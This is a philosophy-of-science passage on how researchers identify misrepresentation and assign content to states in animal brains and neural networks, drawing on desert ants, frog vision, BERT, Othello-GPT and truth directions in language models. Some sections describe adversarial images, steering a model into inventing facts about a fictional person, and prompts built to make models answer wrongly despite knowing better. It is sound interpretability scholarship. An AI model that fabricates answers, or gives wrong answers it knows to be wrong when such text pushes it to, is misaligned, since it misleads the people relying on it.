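Identifying an error seems to require knowing what the internal state represents. Suppose a cell in a frog's brain fires when a lead pellet passes. The firing is an error if the cell represents flies, but not if it represents small dark things. If we had to know what the cell represents before we could identify its errors, the errors couldn't help us find out what it represents.

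Shea replies that signs of trouble often appear first in behaviour. An animal may hesitate, switch back and forth between two options or do something that clearly harms it, and an observer can see this without a theory of its brain. A bird that flies into a window has gone wrong somehow, whatever its visual cells represent. The standard for going wrong comes from the bird's task functions, so we need to know what it has evolved and learned to do and what keeps it alive. Shea therefore thinks research on animals' natural behaviour should be more than background reading for neuroscientists.

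This avoids the circularity, but failure is only a rough guide to false content. An animal with a broken leg may fail to reach its food without misrepresenting anything. False content can also benefit an animal. Baker and colleagues point out that a predator signal may be more useful if it often gives false alarms, because running from a rustle in the grass does little harm, while ignoring a real predator can be fatal. To find the errors in such a signal, we would have to check what was actually in the grass each time the animal fled, because its overall success would not reveal them.

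### Why mistakes separate algorithms

Two algorithms that give the same answers when they work properly tend to make different errors. Someone who adds 47 and 38 in columns and forgets the carry will answer 75, which is ten too low. Someone who counts up from 47 and loses their place is more likely to answer 84 or 86. If most of a child's wrong answers are ten too low, this is evidence that the child adds in columns and carries. The child's correct answers can't provide this evidence, because both methods produce them.

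Mistakes also help us interpret recordings. In the experiment where monkeys had to release a handle once for each dot, researchers couldn't use correct trials to tell a signal of the number of dots from a signal of the number of planned movements, because the two numbers were the same. If a monkey sees four dots and makes three movements, the two signals should differ. Shea thinks researchers concentrate too much on how internal states correlate with stimuli, and should pay more attention to correlations with actions and their outcomes.

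Delays can be as informative as wrong answers. People are slower to name the colour of ink when it spells the name of a different colour (the Stroop effect). The task doesn't require reading, so an algorithm that used only the ink's colour would show no delay. The delay suggests that the word also produces an internal state, and that this state competes with the one for the ink's colour before the person responds.

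Priming also affects how quickly people respond. They recognise "nurse" as a word more quickly after "doctor" than after an unrelated word, so some stage of processing must connect the two, through their meanings or because they often occur together. "Stamp" can also prime "lamp", which has a similar spelling and sound but an unrelated meaning. Psychologists can work out which similarities affect a particular stage by varying how the two stimuli are related.

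### Desert ants on stilts

Saharan desert ants wander in search of food and then walk straight back to the nest. To do this, they need to keep track of how far they have gone. They might count steps, measure time, measure the energy they use or watch the ground move past. On an ordinary trip, all four methods could give about the right answer.

Biologists in Tunisia distinguished between these possibilities by changing the length of the ants' legs halfway through the trip. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they caught the ants, lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles, and cut other ants' legs shorter. Each ant then walked home along a parallel channel, and the biologists recorded where it stopped and began searching back and forth for the nest.

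An ant that counts steps should take as many steps home as it took on the way out, so the distance it walks home should change in proportion to its stride. An ant that measures time should walk home for the same time as it walked out, so the distance should change in proportion to its speed. The predictions in the table come from applying these rules to the 10.20 metres that unaltered ants walked.

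| | Normal legs | Stilts | Shortened legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stride | 13.0 mm | 14.8 mm | 8.6 mm |
| Average speed | 0.31 m/s | 0.29 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| Predicted distance if ants count steps | 10.2 m | 11.6 m | 6.7 m |
| Predicted distance if ants measure time | 10.2 m | 9.5 m | 4.6 m |
| Median distance walked | 10.20 m | 15.30 m | 5.75 m |

Shortening the ants' legs doesn't help much to decide whether they count steps or measure time, because both methods predict that the ants will stop too soon. The stilts are more informative, because ants on stilts walked slightly more slowly than usual, so a timer would have stopped them early, but they went about 5 metres too far. The ants are unlikely to be measuring energy, because they judge distance accurately whatever load they carry. The biologists also covered the floor with sand too fine for the ants to see its grains, which made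 it hard for them to judge distance by sight.

The ants on stilts overshot by more than expected from their strides. The biologists got a closer prediction, 14.25 metres, by assuming that the ants walked at 0.48 metres per second, but the ants they tested averaged 0.29. A later analysis compared strides at the same stepping rate and reported better agreement, but the direction of the error is still stronger evidence than its size.

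The biologists then returned the ants to the nest and tested them again after they had walked to the feeder on their altered legs. This time the ants on stilts searched at 10.55 metres and those with shortened legs at 10.25 metres. The alterations caused errors only when the steps home differed in length from the steps out, so they had not damaged the ants' ability to judge distance.

The ants' internal state seems to represent distance rather than the number of steps. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* notes that the mechanism takes account of the length of the strides as well as their number, since strides vary with speed and load. A mechanism that only counted steps would not need stride length. If the state represented only the number of steps, the ants' count would have been correct and they would have made no error. If it represents distance, their memory of the outward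 trip was accurate, but on the way home the ants on stilts misrepresented how far they had come.

*Two distance memories in desert ants* (Wolf, Wittlinger and Pfeffer, 2018) uses a different error to reveal a mechanism that wasn't apparent when the ants performed correctly. The researchers painted over the lower half of ants' eyes so that the ants couldn't see the ground move past. Ants whose eyes were covered on both the outward and homeward trips searched for the nest at 11.30 metres, close to the control group's 10.75 metres, so vision appeared to make no difference. But ants whose eyes were covered only on the way home searched at 5.70 metres. If the researchers removed the paint after an ant's first turn, the ant resumed its walk towards the nest. The researchers conclude that the ants store a visual record of the distance as well as one based on strides. They leave open whether the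 ant combines the two with varying weights or lets one override the other.

### Faces that aren't there

Illusions can provide the same kind of evidence without any change to the body. Many people see faces in electrical sockets. The fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, responds more strongly to faces than to most other objects. Baker and colleagues ask us to suppose that a socket that looks like a face produces exactly the same activity there as a real face, though they note that the experiment they cite did find differences. If we considered only correlations, we could say that the region represents "a face or something that looks like one" and is never wrong. But if its task is to help us notice other people, its response to the socket is an error.

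The region might instead correctly represent the socket's arrangement of two dark spots above a third, with a later stage misclassifying it as a face. Stimulating the region directly with an electric current partly avoids this problem, because nothing with that arrangement needs to be in view. Baker and colleagues report that such stimulation produces face-like percepts, and that damage to the region impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. The region's activity therefore seems to affect later processing as though a face were present.

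The evidence doesn't fully establish what the region represents. The current may affect connected regions, and a person who reports a face-like shape may be experiencing the arrangement more than the face. The region is also unlikely to represent *whose* face it is, since researchers can decode this more easily from an area further forward in the temporal lobe.

Someone who sees a face in an electrical socket usually still treats it as a socket, so another part of the brain must hold the correct information and control what the person does. Illusions can therefore reveal errors that don't make people act wrongly, although the experimenter then has to rely on people's reports.

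### Four sources of a mistake

When behaviour goes wrong, the state under study may be false, but there are at least three other explanations. A later stage may have misused a true state, noise may have disturbed the process, or the state may accurately represent something other than what we supposed.

| Source of the mistake | State when the mistake occurs | Pattern of mistakes | Effect of setting the state to the supposed true value |
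|---|---|---|---|
| False representation | As it usually is for a condition that is absent | The same inputs tend to cause the same mistake | Behaviour improves |
| True representation, misused later | As it usually is for the condition that is present | Mistakes change when later stages change | Little or none, since the state is already true |
| Noise | Different on repeats of the same input | Mistakes are scattered and most common in close cases | Behaviour improves only if the noise entered before or at this state |
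| True representation of something else | As it usually is for another property that is present | Mistakes occur where the two properties come apart | Behaviour may improve, but the state no longer matches the other property |

Prism goggles, which make people reach to one side of a target, show how information can be misused. Baker and colleagues observe that the goggles preserve nearly all the information about where things are, so measured mutual information would be about the same with or without them. But the usual way of turning that information into a reach no longer works. If practice corrects only this step, the visual state should be the same before and after practice, and the person may still miss with the other hand. If practice changes the visual state instead, performance should change on every task that relies on that state.

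It's also natural to say that someone wearing the goggles misrepresents where the target is. The two descriptions are compatible if they concern different states. One state can correctly represent where light falls on the retina while a later state misrepresents the target's position relative to the body. A diagnosis therefore has to specify which state it is about.

The last row applies to the cell that fires for red apples, from the earlier discussion of information. If we believed that the cell represented ripeness, it would seem to make mistakes only when an apple's colour didn't match its ripeness, and it is never wrong about colour.

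Noise is harder to separate from false representation, because a random disturbance can make a state false on a single trial. Repeating the same input helps. If the state varies around the right value, we can learn from the errors how precise the state is, but little about its content. A consistent error in one direction is better evidence of content, since a proposed algorithm may predict it. Repetition doesn't help if a network computes exactly the same thing each time, so researchers need a different test, such as making small, irrelevant changes to the input.

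### Harding's correction test

Harding proposes an experimental test for the case in the first row of the table. A state misrepresents a property if changing the state to indicate the property's true value, without altering the other information it carries, improves the system's output. In Harding's example, BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because some layer represents "waltzes" as a verb.

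To test this, we train several decoders to predict parts of speech from that layer, then change the activation so that all of them give "noun" a higher probability. Harding uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each decoder's probabilities still are from the truth. When the true label is certain, this is −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the decoder gives to that label. If a decoder's probability for "noun" rises from 10% to 90%, the distance falls from 3.3 bits to 0.15. As in the ablation test, the change should barely affect decoders for other properties. If BERT gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical after the change, the original state misrepresented "waltzes".

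Researchers often do this by using a decoder to calculate which small change to the activation would most increase the probability of the true label, and repeating until the decoder gives the right answer. This relies on one decoder, so the later layers may not respond to the change in the same way. Copying the state from another sentence in which "waltzes" is a noun isn't enough, because, as Harding points out, BERT might misrepresent the word there too.

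BERT might also improve because the change pushes it towards accepting any sentence, whatever its parts of speech. We can check this with "John waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" really is a verb. Changing the state to "noun" should make BERT *less* likely to accept this sentence. If BERT becomes more likely to accept it, we have probably changed the answer directly.

The red-apple cell is also a problem for the test. If an animal relies on the cell to choose ripe apples, silencing it for an unripe red apple will improve the choice, even though the cell correctly signalled the colour. Harding's requirement to leave other information intact should rule this case out, because silencing the cell also removes the signal for red.

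Average improvements can be misleading too. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) examined how language models choose what kind of action to take before using a tool. Changing the models' internal states produced corrections in the intended direction in five model architectures, but often replaced one wrong choice with another or made a right choice wrong. If a change corrects 40 decisions and spoils 25, for example, the net gain of 15 hides the 25 new errors. Researchers should therefore report each decision before and after the change, including those that were initially right.

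### Invented answers in language models

Lindsey and colleagues found a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps explain why it sometimes makes things up. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declines by default to answer questions about unfamiliar things, but internal "known entity" signals override this default, sometimes wrongly. When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a fictional person, the model at first declined to answer. When they artificially introduced signals of familiarity, it made up plausible details about him.

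Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find similar directions in other models. Pushing a chat model's activations one way made it invent facts about unknown entities, and pushing them the other way made it refuse questions about known ones. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on the base model, which suggests that the model learned to refuse during chat training by using a signal it already had.

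The experiments show that such a signal can cause invented answers, but its content could be "I can recall facts about this person" or merely "this name is familiar". If a name is common in the training data but the model can recall almost no facts about the person, the signal would be false on the first reading and true on the second. On the second reading, the error would arise in later stages, which produce an answer as if familiarity guaranteed that the facts were available. The Batkin example can't distinguish these readings, because his name is unfamiliar and the model has no facts about him. A better test would compare familiar names about which the model can recall little with obscure names whose facts it can reliably recall.

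Models sometimes answer wrongly even though they have the necessary knowledge. *HACK* (2025) identifies questions that a model has the knowledge to answer, then adds text designed to cause mistakes. One version describes two students preparing for a test that gives partial points for trying. If the model now answers wrongly, we should suspect a failure to retrieve or use its knowledge before concluding that the knowledge is missing.

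*Represented but misread* (2026) describes a case in which later stages of a model misuse what earlier stages represent. It studies language models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and argues that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. One of its methods joins the early layers of one saved version of a model to the later layers of another. If the wrong judgements appear whenever one version's later layers are used, whichever early layers come before them, those later layers are probably misreading an accurate state. If the wrong judgements depend on which early layers are used instead, the state itself is the more likely source. The method needs a control because two versions may encode the same information in incompatible forms.

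The results of *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) are harder to interpret. Decoders trained on activations from the open model family Qwen distinguished hazardous from benign cases with a score of 98.2%, where chance is 50%. The paper reports a 53-percentage-point gap between this internal knowledge and the model's output. Four kinds of intervention corrected at best a minority of the errors. The paper concludes that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the task but often fails to act on it.

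If the model's internal state is already correct but the model misuses it, we shouldn't expect correcting the state to help much. But we would see the same result if the later layers never read the information that the decoders found, and then it would be wrong to say that the model misuses a representation. To tell the difference, one could remove the information in cases that the model gets right. If its answers get worse, it was using the information at least some of the time.

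### Adversarial images

Engineers can make an image classifier mistake a dog for a cat by changing a photograph so slightly that people see no difference. Harding cites such cases as a main reason for wanting to explain these models. The network may falsely represent a cat, or it may correctly represent something in the image that people don't notice.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested the second idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered images slightly so that one network misclassified them, then labelled each image with that network's incorrect output. They trained a new network on only these images. A person would have seen dogs labelled "cat" and similar mistakes, but the new network still classified ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance. The slight changes must therefore have contained patterns that correlate with cats in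 ordinary photographs.

I think whether a state is wrong depends on its layer. An intermediate state that responds to a fine pattern in cats' fur may be correct about the altered photograph, because the engineers have put the pattern there. The final state is still wrong, because the classifier's task is to sort photographs by the animals in them, and this one shows a dog. The network's mistake is to treat the pattern as sufficient evidence for a cat. We could check this interpretation of the intermediate state by testing whether it responds to the same pattern in ordinary photographs, including photographs of things other than cats.

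Frogs snap at cardboard cut-outs of worms, which suggests that they detect prey from features the cut-outs share with worms, such as shape and movement. Baker and colleagues point out that this inference holds only if the cut-outs engage the same mechanisms as real prey. Researchers who use adversarial images should likewise check that an altered image acts through the states the network normally uses.

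### Redescribing errors as correct behaviour

Geiger and colleagues raise a more general problem in their essay on computational explanation. Suppose an algorithm matches a network on every input except one, where the network treats two different objects as the same. We would like to say that an internal state misrepresents the objects. But another algorithm could include this exception as a rule. It would match the network perfectly, and its contents would never be false. To say that the network misrepresents the objects, we need a reason to prefer the first algorithm even though it is less accurate.

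One possible reason to choose the original algorithm is that a larger system may treat the odd response as an error and tend to correct it, so the original algorithm acts as a standard towards which the network moves. The original algorithm may also be simpler, and choosing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions in general.

Simplicity and prediction won't always favour the algorithm we want, as the small same-or-different network from the previous section shows. Let d₁ and d₂ be the sizes of the differences within the two pairs. The network answers "different" when

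|d₁ − d₂| > 0.99(d₁ + d₂),

which is true exactly when one difference is more than 199 times the other. This accounts for its wrong answer to (200,0,1,0), where the differences are 200 and 1. The 199-times rule is short, and it predicts this answer when the original three-step algorithm doesn't.

However, the more exact rule doesn't make the network's answer right, because the task was to say whether the pairs were alike, and that standard of success doesn't depend on either algorithm. If nothing fixed the task, I don't see how simplicity alone could make the answer an error. The rule also helps us see that the network's first layer correctly registers a mismatch in both pairs, and that the mistake arises when later units compare the sizes of the mismatches. An exact algorithm can therefore change our view of which state is false.

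### Yetman's denial that misrepresentation is a criterion

Yetman agrees with much of Harding's account but leaves misrepresentation out of the conditions for being a representation. He uses the earlier examples of the misread map and the map that is right only about the highways to conclude that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. He adds that knowledge is a kind of representation but can't be false, since nobody can *know* that Paris is in Spain.

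The point about use is correct, and it is why we separate false states from misused ones. But it doesn't show that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it, because the explanation of a mistake can include both a false content and the algorithm that acts on it. The argument from knowledge is also weaker than it looks, because although a belief can't be false while it counts as knowledge, the same kind of internal state could have occurred when the facts were different, and it would then have been false.

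Harding's criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle. If it weren't, the disjunction problem would return, and the frog's cell would represent flies, pellets and anything else that set it off. Yetman is right that we needn't observe an error before we call something a representation. A state may always have been accurate because the conditions that would make it false never occurred. Experimenters can sometimes create those conditions, as the biologists did by putting ants on stilts.

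## Choosing between rival descriptions of the content

Suppose researchers have shown that a frog needs certain cells to catch prey, and that stimulating them makes it snap at empty air. The cells might still represent flies, food or small dark moving things. Around a pond these are mostly the same objects, so the cells carry information about all three, and the frog uses that information whichever description we choose. Which of the frog's responses count as mistakes depends on which description is correct.

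| What the frog snaps at | If the cells represent flies | If they represent food | If they represent small dark moving things |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A lead pellet | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |
| A poisonous fly | Correct | Mistake | Correct |
| A scrap of meat on a thread | Mistake | Correct | Correct |

Philosophers call this problem indeterminacy of content. More recordings from the same pond would not solve it.

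### Three verdicts on the frog

The cells are retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described them in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959).

Millikan argues that the frog's internal state represents food. In her view, we should identify its content by asking what had to be true for snapping to help past frogs survive and reproduce. Snapping helped when it put something nutritious in the frog's stomach, and the food's colour made no difference to its nutritional value.

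Neander favours the description "small, dark, moving thing". When a frog snaps at a pellet, nothing inside the frog has malfunctioned, so she sees no reason to say that its cells misrepresent the pellet. She also cites research on toads, which found that certain midbrain cells respond to anything that moves like a worm, including things the toad can't eat, and ignore food that doesn't move that way. "Moving wormlike stimulus" therefore describes what the cells respond to better than "toad food" does.

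Shea replies that a state can be false even when every part of the animal works as it should, because the surroundings may differ from those in which the behaviour developed. He also thinks Neander's choice of content explains failure badly. A toad will go hungry if it moves to a place full of small dark things that aren't prey. If its cells represent small dark things, their representations are accurate every time, so their content doesn't explain the hunger.

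A defender of Neander could answer that it does, once we add that the small dark things in the new place are inedible. Shea's test depends on whether an explanation needs such an addition.

### Shea's explanatory test

Shea looks for the correlation that explains success at the task without relying on a second one. The frog's cells correlate with flies, and this directly explains how the tongue catches flies. Their correlation with small dark moving things explains it only if we add that such things are usually flies. Their correlation with the pattern of light on the retina also needs a second correlation to explain the catch, even though it is probably stronger than their correlation with flies. A stronger correlation therefore doesn't necessarily determine the content.

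He uses further considerations to exclude other candidates:

- "Something that promotes survival" restates the frog's success and doesn't explain it.
- "A fly that isn't poisonous, contains the right proteins and isn't too fast" lists background conditions that a causal explanation would normally leave out.
- "Any of the three species that the frog's ancestors ate" is an arbitrary list, and such lists rarely explain why a correlation holds.
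- "Something worth eating" would apply equally to the frog's other ways of catching prey, and so would hide how they differ.
- "A fly somewhere nearby" ignores the fact that different cells send the tongue to different places.

This leaves "fly at this location" and "flying nutritious object at this location". Shea doesn't choose between them, and says loosely that the cells represent something "flyish". His reasoning draws heavily on Millikan's, but he also requires the state to carry information about the condition it represents, which further limits the candidates.

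In section 4.2 of the book, Shea adds an evidential test in which we imagine strengthening or weakening each correlation while holding everything else fixed. The best candidate is the one whose strengthening most improves performance and whose weakening most impairs it. Suppose a frog's cells fire 100 times, 95 of them at small dark moving things, and 80 of those are flies, which it catches. If every firing coincided with a small dark moving thing, and the same proportion were flies, the frog would catch about 84 flies. If every firing coincided with a fly, it would catch 100.

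The test must be restricted to natural properties. Otherwise "a fly is there and nothing else is about to go wrong" would always beat "a fly is there". The test can also give the wrong answer, because a backup mechanism can hide the effect of weakening a correlation.

Sometimes the test is inconclusive. Shea discusses ALCOVE, a network that sorts objects into two categories by first recognising the individual object. Confusing two objects in the same category doesn't cause a sorting error, so performance improves equally whether the middle layer gets better at tracking individuals or categories. Shea looks at the whole algorithm and concludes that the middle layer represents individuals, because if it already represented the category, the content of the layers would not explain how the network works out the category.

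### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello-GPT, the small transformer that learned to continue Othello games from lists of moves, shows how the choice of description can affect an experiment. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained decoders to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear decoders always had error rates of at least 20%, only slightly better than the roughly 27% they achieved on an untrained network. Non-linear decoders had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. These results suggested that the network represented the board non-linearly.

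Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by whether it was black or white. With the new labels, a linear decoder was right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 75% for black and white.

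A little algebra explains the difference. Let s be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when

s × p = 1

and white when s × p = −1. As with the ripe green and unripe red apples in an earlier example, no weighted sum can separate these cases, so a linear decoder fails on colour even if the activations contain both s and p in a simple form.

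Both teams also changed the activations to see whether the network would predict moves as though a disc had changed sides. Li and colleagues adjusted them in small steps until the non-linear decoder's output matched the altered board. Nanda and colleagues added a vector for "mine" or "yours". The table shows the average number of errors in the network's predictions, measured against the legal moves on the altered board.

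| Change to the board | No intervention | Li and colleagues' method | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disc changes sides | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| A disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

On any single turn, changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" also changes its colour, so success on one turn doesn't show whether the network represents the disc's owner or its colour. But Nanda and colleagues used the same vector whichever player was about to move. A vector for "black" would have given the disc to the wrong player on every other turn.

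Shea's explanatory test supports the same description. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, whichever player is moving. We can therefore explain legal play directly by whose disc is on each square, but to explain it by the disc's colour we must also say whose turn it is. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which also fits this description.

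Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. We could say that the neuron represents distance non-linearly, or that it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. The choice matters little here, because each quantity determines the other, so no error by the network could favor one description over the other.

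### Does the network have a coherent board?

A network could represent who owns each square without using a single board to guide every move. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the whole board becomes decodable. This happened even when they required only the squares that make the legal moves possible to be decodable. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet changing the represented board state still worked at this stage, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may use the board and some shortcuts together.

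Later work has often emphasised the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier findings as a two-step procedure in which the network updates its model of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves. Even transformers with one layer and one attention head develop linear representations of the board state. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the network as having learned a hidden model of both the rules and the board.

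Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, are more sceptical. They trained networks of five designs on Othello, then taught them new tasks from small sets of examples. For each task, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often different answers when the boards differ.

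| Transformer | Treats the same board alike | Distinguishes different boards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello first | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Not trained on Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |

A score of 1 is perfect on both measures. Learning Othello made the transformer no more consistent about the board and more likely to confuse different boards. All five designs tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues retrained Mamba networks, one of the five designs, to report the board, the reported boards contained mistakes but often allowed exactly the right moves. They conclude that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

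This doesn't invalidate the results of the earlier interventions, which tested the states in the task the network originally learned. A network retrained on a new task may learn shortcuts that bypass those states. Vafa and colleagues also cite 2024 work that found a "bag of heuristics" in Othello-GPT, but the network still needs states that represent the squares to apply a rule such as "this move is legal if that square is mine and the one between is yours".

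From these results, we have good evidence for states that represent who owns particular squares, but much weaker evidence for a complete board that the network can use for any purpose. The original training favoured legal moves, so it did little to make the network track squares that don't affect them. We could learn more by checking whether the decoders' mistakes are concentrated on those squares.

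### What "truth directions" represent

Linear decoders can also separate true statements from false ones in the activations of many language models. Researchers call the direction a decoder finds a "truth direction", but it could represent whether a statement is true, whether people widely believe it, or whether someone is likely to write it. Most statements in a typical training set don't distinguish these possibilities, but the following ones do.

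| Statement | True | Widely believed | Often written |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Moon is made of cheese | No | No | Yes |
| 7,919 is not divisible by 13 | Yes | No (few people have a view) | No |
| A grape weighs less than a chair | Yes | Yes | No |

Negation exposes a cruder alternative. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues modelled the activations for a statement as

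a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G follows truth in general, while t_P reverses when the statement contains "not".

| Statement | Along t_G | Along t_P |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |
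| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 |

The last column is positive whenever the statement pairs Paris with France, even if it denies the connection. A decoder trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two directions apart. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), directions from early layers may reflect such surface features and generalize poorly to other tasks. The layer where truth becomes linearly decodable also depends on whether the model must recall a fact or reason in several steps, so a result from one layer may not hold at the next.

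*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared truth with the beliefs of past eras. A decoder that separated statements people of an era believed from statements they considered false used a direction almost at right angles to the truth direction. This makes it unlikely that the truth direction represents what people of that era believed. The result is weaker evidence about present-day belief, which agrees with the truth on most of the statements researchers use for training. The paper also acknowledges that truth decoders may follow coherence or likelihood.

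In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers found a truth direction in the open model Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned models. It still separated true from false statements, with a median score of 0.96, where chance is 0.5. The researchers had fine-tuned models on competing sets of claims, called "worlds". In all 12 cases they could test, negating claims from a model's own world moved them towards "false", and negating claims from rival worlds moved them towards "true".

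The direction therefore follows the claims a particular model has learned to accept, which may be false. It could still represent truth, since a misinformed model would *misrepresent* false claims as true. But fine-tuning a model on certain claims also makes those claims more likely as text, so the direction could represent likelihood instead. Statements like the one about cheese would be a better test, because a model can predict that people will write the sentence and still answer that it is false.

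Labeling statements as true or false causes further problems, because some statements are neither and the researcher's labels may not match what the model knows (*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, 2025). A score halfway between true and false could mean that the model is uncertain or that the decoder can't classify the statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and acknowledges that such decoders may measure something other than truth. It didn't test whether the models use these directions, although it cites experiments by Marks and Tegmark (2023) in which changing truth directions had strong effects.

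So the evidence counts against simple sensitivity to "not", at least in later layers, but it doesn't yet show whether the content is truth or likelihood. On Shea's test, the answer may depend on training. If a model has learned only to predict text, tracking what a writer is likely to assert explains its success directly, and tracking truth helps only because writers often assert what is true. If training also rewarded answers that someone had checked against the facts, truth is a stronger candidate for the content.

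### Labels from inputs and labels from effects

Researchers can label a sparse autoencoder's feature by the inputs that activate it most, or by how the model's output changes when they strengthen it. Suppose a feature is active in text that follows an opening bracket, and strengthening it makes a closing bracket more probable. The input label would be "inside brackets" and the output label would be "close the bracket".

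In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers connects the two approaches to theories of content. Input labels fit theories that emphasise the information a state carries, and output labels fit theories that emphasise how the state is used.

Shea emphasises effects partly because what produces a state can differ from what makes the resulting behaviour succeed. He imagines a rainforest frog that lays its eggs in small pools of water. Nearly all the pools in its habitat are inside pitcher plants, and the frog finds them by the plants' appearance and smell. A label based on the input would be "pitcher plant". But the frog needs water, and laying eggs in a pool elsewhere would not be a failure. Shea concludes that the frog represents the location of water. Landau and Keren likewise conclude that, in machine learning, content depends partly on what a system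 is set up to do with a state.

Sometimes both labels are right. Shea allows a state to have both descriptive content, about how things are, and directive content, about what the system is to bring about. A state in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, seems to correlate with needing sugar on the input side and with getting sugar on the output side. The bracket feature could similarly have the descriptive content that a bracket is open and the directive content to close it.

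*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argues that a good description needs evidence about both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. It proposes two ways to describe the effect on output that need little compute. One converts the feature's direction directly into the tokens it promotes, and the other strengthens the feature and records which tokens become more probable. Both can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, so they may miss a feature that mainly affects calculations in later layers.

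A clear label does not guarantee that a feature has useful effects. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that, among the features most effective for steering a model's behaviour, those that are easier to interpret are not reliably more useful. Effects can also mislead if researchers push a feature far beyond its normal range. A label such as "Paris" doesn't specify what kind of content the feature has. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), citing Chalmers, notes that talk of "features" can obscure whether a state represents an object, a property or a relation.

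### Egan's view that content is a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that there is one right answer. Her argument in *How to Think about Mental Content* begins with Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage of visual processing smooths the image and calculates how sharply the light changes across it. This mathematical description would hold wherever the mechanism was, even if it processed sounds. When vision scientists add that its outputs represent edges, they connect the mathematics to seeing, the ability they set out to explain. Egan calls this addition an "intentional gloss".

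Egan illustrates the point with a mechanism whose states track the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism tracks shadows. An author who wants to sell one textbook on both planets writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers both. No natural fact rules out this description, but readers on Earth find the book awkward and stop buying it. For Egan, the choice between "edge" and "edgedow" depends on what an audience wants explained, and she thinks the search for the single correct content of the frog's cells is "something of a fool's errand".

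In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) applies this to Shea's test. Flies, nutritious flying objects and small dark moving things all cause the frog's cells to fire, and all three relations are objective. If we describe the task as getting nutrients, the explanation that mentions nutrition is shorter and clearer. But the preference for short, clear explanations is ours, so it can't determine which of the three the cells represent.

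Shea answers that causal explanations describe real dependence, and that a theory of content may rely on them as other sciences do. If causal explanation turned out to depend on our interests, every science would share the problem. The frog's candidate contents also differ in more than brevity, since a white fly would still feed the frog and a dark pellet would not. Egan's three causal statements are about what makes the cells fire, which depends on darkness and not on nutrition. Shea's explanation is about why firing helped frogs survive, which depends on nutrition instead. Egan is right that we choose which question to ask, but once we ask about success, the answer doesn't depend on our preferences.

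Egan also thinks the explanation could do without content, because we could describe the internal states, their correlations with the world and the algorithm without using the word "represents". Shea responds that this concedes everything he needs, because he thinks those same facts give a state its content, so only the label remains in dispute. Egan denies that the disagreement is merely verbal. The disagreement matters less to an experimenter than it seems to, since on either view the correlations and causal effects have to be real.

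### Doing without a single definition

Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* defends a realist account that doesn't define representation. He suggests that talk of representation lets scientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another. His example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device that calculates the movements of the Sun and Moon. Researchers describe one part, a pin that slides in a slot, as representing the Moon's uneven motion. From this description, they know what the part's movements must correspond to if their model is accurate, and they can check whether it is. On this view, a content claim can lead to a true or false model of the causal structure even if "represents" doesn't name a special relation.

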